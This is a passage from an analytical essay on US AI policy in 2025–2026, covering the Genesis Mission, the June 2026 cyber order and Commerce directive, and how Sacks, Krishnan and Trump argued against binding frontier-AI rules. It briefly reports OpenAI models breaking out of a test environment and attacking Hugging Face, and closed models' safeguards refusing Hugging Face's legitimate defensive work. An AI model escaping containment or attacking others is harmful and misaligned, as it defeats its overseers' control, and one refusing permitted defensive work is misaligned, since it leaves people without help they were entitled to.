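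Sacks was rejecting the idea that AI was about to run out of control, while Trump was announcing a science program. Trump adopted the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's comparison with the Manhattan Project, but not its goal of acquiring AGI.

The order directs the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines its supercomputers, commercial cloud services and the government's scientific data. Scientists would use it to train models for particular fields and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The Energy Secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 to identify the computers, 120 to choose the first datasets and 240 to review robotic laboratories. Within 270 days he had to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge. He must also report to the president every year on results such as publications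 and prototypes.

These deadlines are urgent by the standards of a large federal department, but Trump promised no money. By comparison, the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money, and tested a bomb about three years after it began in 1942.

FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reported that about 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion to Genesis by its first anniversary. Companies had committed another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help. The White House had asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. Both chambers of Congress rejected the request, and a Senate committee recommended capping Genesis work in three of the department's offices at about $468 million.

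Darío Gil, the Genesis Mission's director, said "We are limited by funding" and described the mission as a ten-year undertaking that could not reach its full scale without Congress. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reported that he also disputed claims that his office was diverting research funds to the mission. The dispute was probably hard to avoid, because agencies have to pay for Genesis largely from existing budgets until Congress provides new money.

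The work moved fairly quickly. In July 2026 the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) announced nearly 300 projects, chosen from applications in all 50 states. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026) gives the final number for the first year as 297, out of more than 5,000 proposals. Gil's stated goal is to double, within a decade, the productivity of the trillion dollars a year that America spends on research and development. That requires productivity growth of about 7% a year, which would be remarkable for science, and a list of funded projects is not evidence that it is happening.

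In October the department gave another $159 million to 12 larger projects, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026). One builds a detailed computer model of a fusion machine, and another looks for ways to extract rare-earth elements from American sources. Researchers in San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold to train models that could help develop hardier crops. Fermilab, a physics laboratory, wants to cut the time it takes to design certain specialized chips from months to minutes.

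The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) calls this work "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". None of the projects just described needs superintelligence. Fourteen months after Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, a federal department was using an even grander term for grants on crops and rare earths. The label does not show that officials had changed their minds about AGI, but it makes their position harder to follow.

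The Genesis Mission is mostly compatible with the view that AI progress is slow, because its subject is science. A model that predicts how a molecule folds can be valuable even if chatbots never improve again, and better research tools would help America no matter when AGI arrives. Genesis fits the adoption race best, though the adopters are laboratories rather than offices. It also has a military side, since the order includes national security sites.

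Sacks had doubted a takeoff partly because models depended so much on people. In his order, Trump anticipates AI agents that test hypotheses and laboratories in which AI directs the experiments. People could still choose the questions, so this doesn't contradict Sacks, but it would give AI more autonomy than he described.

Biotechnology, with its risk of engineered viruses, is also one of the order's priority fields. Trump required strict vetting of the platform's users, controls on access to its data and high cybersecurity standards. He evidently thought powerful scientific AI needed some safeguards, at least when the government owned it.

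### Comparing the three

None of these policies commits the government to building AGI. The chip sales are the best evidence of what officials believed, since anyone who expected a close race to AGI would have blocked H200 sales to China. The data center policy is the weakest evidence because people with almost any view of AI could have supported it. The Genesis Mission falls between the two. Its subject and budget suit a useful technology that takes decades to change the economy, and only the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests greater urgency.

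So the administration's conduct was more consistent than its language. The simpler explanation for why it licensed so many chips for China is that officials meant it when they denied that AGI was imminent. If they privately believed AGI was imminent and denied it to avoid regulation, as a critic might say, the licenses need another explanation, such as that officials gave in to Nvidia's lobbying.

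The same policies make Sacks's claim that every month counts harder to defend. The gain from extra chips can be calculated in the same way as the delay from a safety rule. With 2.5-fold growth a year, sales that raised a Chinese developer's computing power by 10% would put it 38 days ahead of where it would otherwise be. A safety rule that raised an American company's costs by 1% would delay it by about four days. Someone who believes every month counts should therefore worry more about the chips than about the rule, unless he is confident that the chips would only replace Huawei's.

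## Opposition to safety rules as models grew stronger in 2026

By the middle of 2026, frontier models could break into computer systems and help with AI research, which made it harder to believe that AI was far from dangerous. If Sacks and Krishnan opposed safety rules mainly because they believed that, their opposition should have softened. If they kept opposing rules for other reasons, the slow-progress claim was probably an extra argument they didn't need.

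The test has weaknesses. It reveals little about someone who still thought progress was slow, so it works best for a speaker who changed his mind about AI. Sacks and Krishnan had both left government by July, so they no longer had to answer for what happened next. Anyone who softened their opposition that summer may also have been reacting to serious hacking incidents rather than to AI progress in general. In July, for example, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Finally, accepting a voluntary measure doesn't show that an official would accept a legal duty.

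### The order and the directive of June 2026

Concern about hacking prompted the first shift in policy. In the spring, Anthropic told the administration about Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws. Trump was due to sign an order in response on 21 May, but put it off because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* mentions concerns that the earlier version would make America less competitive.

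Trump signed a narrower order on 2 June (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It tells agencies to design a framework in which developers can ask whether a model they are building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The public might have to wait longer, because the trusted partners get the model first, although Mitchell described the period as 30 days before release. The government helps choose these partners, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can fix their systems before attackers get similar tools.

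No company has to do any of this. The binding parts of the order apply to federal agencies, which must strengthen their own defenses and set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws. Trump also wrote that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or approval before release. This means only that the section does not create that power. Congress could still create it, and an agency could still use a power it already has. Some of Trump's own officials had publicly likened the planned framework to an "FDA for AI", and Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* describes the clause as forbidding that approach, which goes further than the clause's wording.

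On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's office issued a national security directive barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version for ordinary users. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. The company said it received about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), an article sympathetic to Sacks. The restriction was temporary. The government also paused the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

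In June, the law firm Ropes & Gray wrote in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order was "voluntary in form" but was also the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. Agencies had until 1 August to build the framework. The policy writer Anton Leicht complained in *Locked Down* that the administration then refused to publish it, so outsiders can't easily tell what companies have agreed to or how free they are to decline.

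### Sacks

Sacks had doubted the warnings well before GPT-5. On the *All-In* podcast in May 2025, he said it was legitimate to worry that AI might grow beyond human control or destroy many jobs, but that there was "simply no evidence" to justify how much people were hyping these concerns. He suspected Anthropic of having an agenda. By October he was accusing it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts. Regulatory capture means companies bending regulation to their own advantage, for example by supporting rules that only the largest firms can afford to follow.

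Sacks likened Mythos to a cyber weapon in a Fox Business interview on 8 June 2026, and in the same interview he said there was "almost like a moral panic" around AI. These views can be consistent, because a weapon can do great damage without threatening humanity. But a cyber weapon in private hands seems to be the kind of real problem that he agreed the government should act on. Five days later he defended the Commerce directive and said "the ball is in Anthropic's court". He was willing to let the government stop a particular model but did not want a general process for deciding which models to stop.

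In August, Sacks criticized a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry body that would test the most capable models before release. Supporters compared it to FINRA, a private organization that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", referring to the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. He predicted that models would wait in line for tests and that China would win. He thought the term "self-regulating" was misleading because the body would report to the government. He also warned that its voluntary standards would become mandatory and hurt open-weight models, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026).

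The same month, he wrote that Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while he and his allies thought it "too powerful to centralize". In this argument, AI's power is a reason to oppose regulators, so his case gets stronger as models improve. In his August 2025 post, he already valued open-source models because they make monopoly less likely (Fortune, 2025). But in 2025 he had also relied heavily on the absence of a takeoff, and by August 2026 he was relying much more on the dangers of central control.

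On 7 November, four days after Democrats won both houses of Congress, he predicted that a federal department would review frontier models and demand changes to what they say about politics. He said the result would be "a surveillance and censorship state that's turbocharged by superintelligence". By then the administration had adopted "super intelligence" as its name for AI, so he may not have meant a system far beyond human ability. But he also said the technology would make censorship "infinitely more powerful" than it was during the COVID pandemic, which is hard to reconcile with AI being a modest tool.

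Fear of central control is a respectable reason to oppose a licensing agency, but it is also a reason to oppose the directive that Sacks defended. The directive gave Anthropic 90 minutes, while a bill that senators from both parties were negotiating before the election would let the government block unsafe models but let companies challenge the decision in federal court. Someone who fears arbitrary power over AI should prefer the bill, unless he expects regulators to use a permanent power far more often or for political ends. Sacks does expect this, citing the pressure that officials put on social media companies during the pandemic. That pressure is a fair reason to limit tests to areas such as hacking and biology, but a weaker reason to have no tests at all.

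Sacks's remarks in September are the best evidence of what he objected to. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development of frontier AI. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks replied that the "easiest way not to build superintelligence" was for them to agree not to build it. But he said they should stop asking for an approval process and for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

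Three months earlier, Sacks had said that every month counted in the race with China. If two of America's leading companies slowed down by choice, the country could lose months just as it could under a law. Sacks may have doubted that they would slow down, or he may have expected other American companies to keep going. Taken at face value, though, his reply shows that he objected to compulsion more than to delay. To slow down together, the companies could also need the exemption he refused, because competitors who agree not to build a product may be breaking antitrust law.

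Instead of approval, he wanted product liability, under which a company pays for the harm its products cause. Under strict liability, which the European Union was due to extend to standalone software from 9 December, a victim does not have to prove that the maker was careless. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without making them wait for permission, but it works poorly when the harm is more than the company can pay for. If a developer with $50 million in assets releases a model that causes $5 billion of damage, the victims can recover at most 1% of their losses from the developer, which therefore has little financial reason to prevent the rest. Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May, could pay for far bigger accidents. Liability therefore restrains large developers more than it restrains the small ones Sacks wants to protect.

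Amodei responded to the accusation of regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favor smaller ones, often by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training cost. Whether such exemptions protect smaller firms depends on where the threshold is set. On 30 November Sacks attacked a proposal to apply safety rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, noting that the leading models use about a hundred times as much, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. If training compute grows fivefold a year, frontier models passed that threshold about three years earlier, so the rule could well apply to smaller companies. The objection is sensible, but it is a reason to raise the threshold rather than abandon the rule.

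In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026), the journalist Jeremy Kahn replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though it regulates them more strictly than the federal government regulates AI companies. The comparison shows that an industry can stay competitive under safety rules. It does not answer the worry about speed, because a delayed restaurant inspection does not put a country behind its rivals. Kahn addresses that worry better when he notes that America won the Cold War with fairly strict rules on making and transporting nuclear material.

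In a clip that circulated on 1 December, Sacks said he feared that a frontier company would train a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species free to reject human instructions, which he called "a recipe for Frankenstein". He blamed Anthropic's way of training its model, though he did not say such a system was close. In August 2025 he had said that models had no ability to set their own objectives. He was now expressing a fear of losing control of AI, which he had once mocked as a doomer narrative.

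Sacks continued to oppose an approval agency, but his emphasis had changed. His case no longer depended on the argument from lack of evidence, though he had not given that argument up. He still said in September that the fear was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

### Krishnan

Krishnan told the Financial Times on 3 July, as he was leaving government, that there would "not be an FDA for AI". He argued that progress would slow if developers needed lawyers to take each model through a central agency. PYMNTS relayed his remarks in *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’*. These objections concern bureaucracy and would apply whether AI was improving quickly or slowly.

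On the legal podcast *Law, disrupted*, recorded on 28 July, he told the host, John Quinn, that "we are riding this exponent", that models would keep getting better faster, and that the next 18 months to two years would be critical. Eleven months earlier he had called imminent AGI a harmful distraction. The two statements are compatible, since models can improve ever faster for two years and still fall short of AGI. But they give very different impressions of how urgent AI policy was.

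Krishnan denied Quinn's suggestion that the administration had flip-flopped on regulation. He said that "two things can be true": nobody should need a lawyer's application to launch a model, and the government should still protect the country's infrastructure. He recalled Vice President Vance asking who would protect a water treatment plant in Indiana without a large security budget. He thought it was "perfectly reasonable" for defenders to see a dangerous model a few days before attackers did. He wanted this early access to cover only a few companies and a narrow set of abilities, mainly hacking.

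He also praised Hassabis's idea as "a wonderful proposal" and compared it to Hollywood studios setting up their own film ratings so that the government would not. Within weeks Sacks was calling the same idea terrible. The two men had made much the same case in 2025, but they now disagreed about whether an industry body should test models before release. Neither wanted a government agency to approve models.

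Krishnan gave his weakest answer when asked whether the government might block a release. He called the question "theoretical and moot" because companies and officials work together so well. About six weeks earlier, a federal directive had led Anthropic to take two models offline. Cooperation may have been good afterward, but a company has a strong reason to cooperate when it knows the government can issue such a directive.

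The directive also hurt Krishnan's own goal in the race, which he measured by market share. On the podcast, he described ambassadors' anger that the Biden administration had denied American technology to allies. The June directive denied it more abruptly. According to Kahn, it helped prompt the British government to study how much the country would suffer without American frontier models, and it intensified a debate over whether Britain should depend on them. Foreign customers might have worried less about a published rule with a fixed review period, because they could have planned around it.

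Krishnan drew a different lesson from the Hugging Face attack than most safety advocates did. Safeguards on the leading closed models had blocked Hugging Face's requests for help defending itself because the work looked like hacking, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model. Krishnan called this a wonderful advertisement for open weights, though he wished the model had been American. The example shows a real drawback of crude safeguards, but it is less comforting than he made it sound, because attackers can use open-weight models just as freely.

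Krishnan's argument against regulation changed, but his position softened only slightly. He stopped citing doubts about AGI and relied instead on the burdens of bureaucracy. He still rejected licensing, but he now publicly supported early government access and an industry testing body. He may have been open to such measures all along, since he said the Action Plan had taken AI's risks seriously from the start.

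### Trump

Trump is a useful comparison because he opposed regulation without arguing that AI progress was slow. His claim "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" makes sense only if AI is extremely powerful, so he had no skepticism to abandon when models improved, and his main position stayed the same. In mid-September, after the calls to slow down, Axios reported that he considered "a strong, smart president" the only guardrail AI needs. Later that month, CBS News quoted him saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

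Trump did accept some contact with Beijing. After his summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios. Reuters reported that China called it simply an AI dialogue. Rivals can race and still want to prevent an accident from starting a war, as Washington and Moscow did when they set up a hotline in 1963. The dialogue suggests that Trump's government thought AI could cause an international crisis, but it doesn't require companies to do anything.

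Four days later he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) says the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now, so it covers ordinary software as well as frontier models. The order calls for a new definition to be proposed within 60 days, but only Congress can change the law. On 8 October Trump wrote that the White House considered anyone who kept saying "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". None of this is evidence that he thought machines had surpassed people. A White House spokeswoman said the name should reflect the technology's "full promise and opportunities".

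Also on 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the 308-word White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to set up internal controls and teams to monitor their models, work with outside auditors, and create an independent committee to oversee those teams. In December, after officials met the companies, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that the teams and auditors were due by the end of the year and the committee's first meeting by 31 January 2027.

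Trump called the accord morally binding, but he can't enforce it. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, said in the Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) that it was "no substitute for hard law". The accord could still gain some legal weight indirectly because, as Arnold & Porter note, voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that did not sign. A court might then treat a company without outside auditors as careless, which would make the liability that Sacks prefers more demanding.

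The accord and the June order partly reverse one of Trump's own decisions. His administration had canceled a Biden-era requirement that developers share safety test results with the government. In 2026 it sought much of the same information through voluntary requests, asking developers to share their most capable models before release and to let auditors in.

Trump did not become more cautious in public. In October he created a Super Intelligence Force to keep America in the lead, headed by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. In November, according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026), he urged states to welcome the technology because it would make them "RICH". His reasons were still winning and wealth. He stopped objecting to pre-release testing as long as it was voluntary, but he still opposed general legal duties.

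### Whether the slow-progress claim had mattered

None of the three men switched from opposing legal duties for frontier developers to supporting them, even though AI had clearly become more capable. Krishnan's case is the most informative because he came to describe progress as fast but still rejected licensing. This is fairly good evidence that their opposition did not depend on the claim that progress was slow.

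Some Republicans did move toward legislation. John Thune and Ted Cruz, two leading Senate Republicans, were among those negotiating the bill to block unsafe models. Nathaniel Moran, a House Republican, joined a Democrat in proposing to let the Homeland Security secretary shut down AI products. They had seen the same models and incidents as Sacks. Voters may have influenced them too. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

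Democrats will control Congress from January, and one of them, Lori Trahan, is reworking the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. If it passed, Congress would be regulating a process that Sacks said in 2025 was not happening. Opponents could still say that such research is too slow to need rules, but METR's findings at Anthropic make that harder to argue, and complaints about queues or censorship don't address that research.

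The administration conceded the most on hacking, where officials had a specific model, a list of vulnerable systems and a rough idea of who might attack them. Forecasts of AGI were less concrete. This suggests that safety advocates will persuade skeptical officials more easily by showing what a model can do than by predicting when AGI will arrive, though in 2026 even the demonstration led mostly to voluntary measures and one hurried directive.

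The slow-progress claim may still have influenced other people. A senator who heard in August 2025 that the idea of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong" might have put off a bill for a year, even if the man who said it would have opposed the bill anyway. Sacks and Krishnan's 2026 statements are not evidence for or against such an influence.
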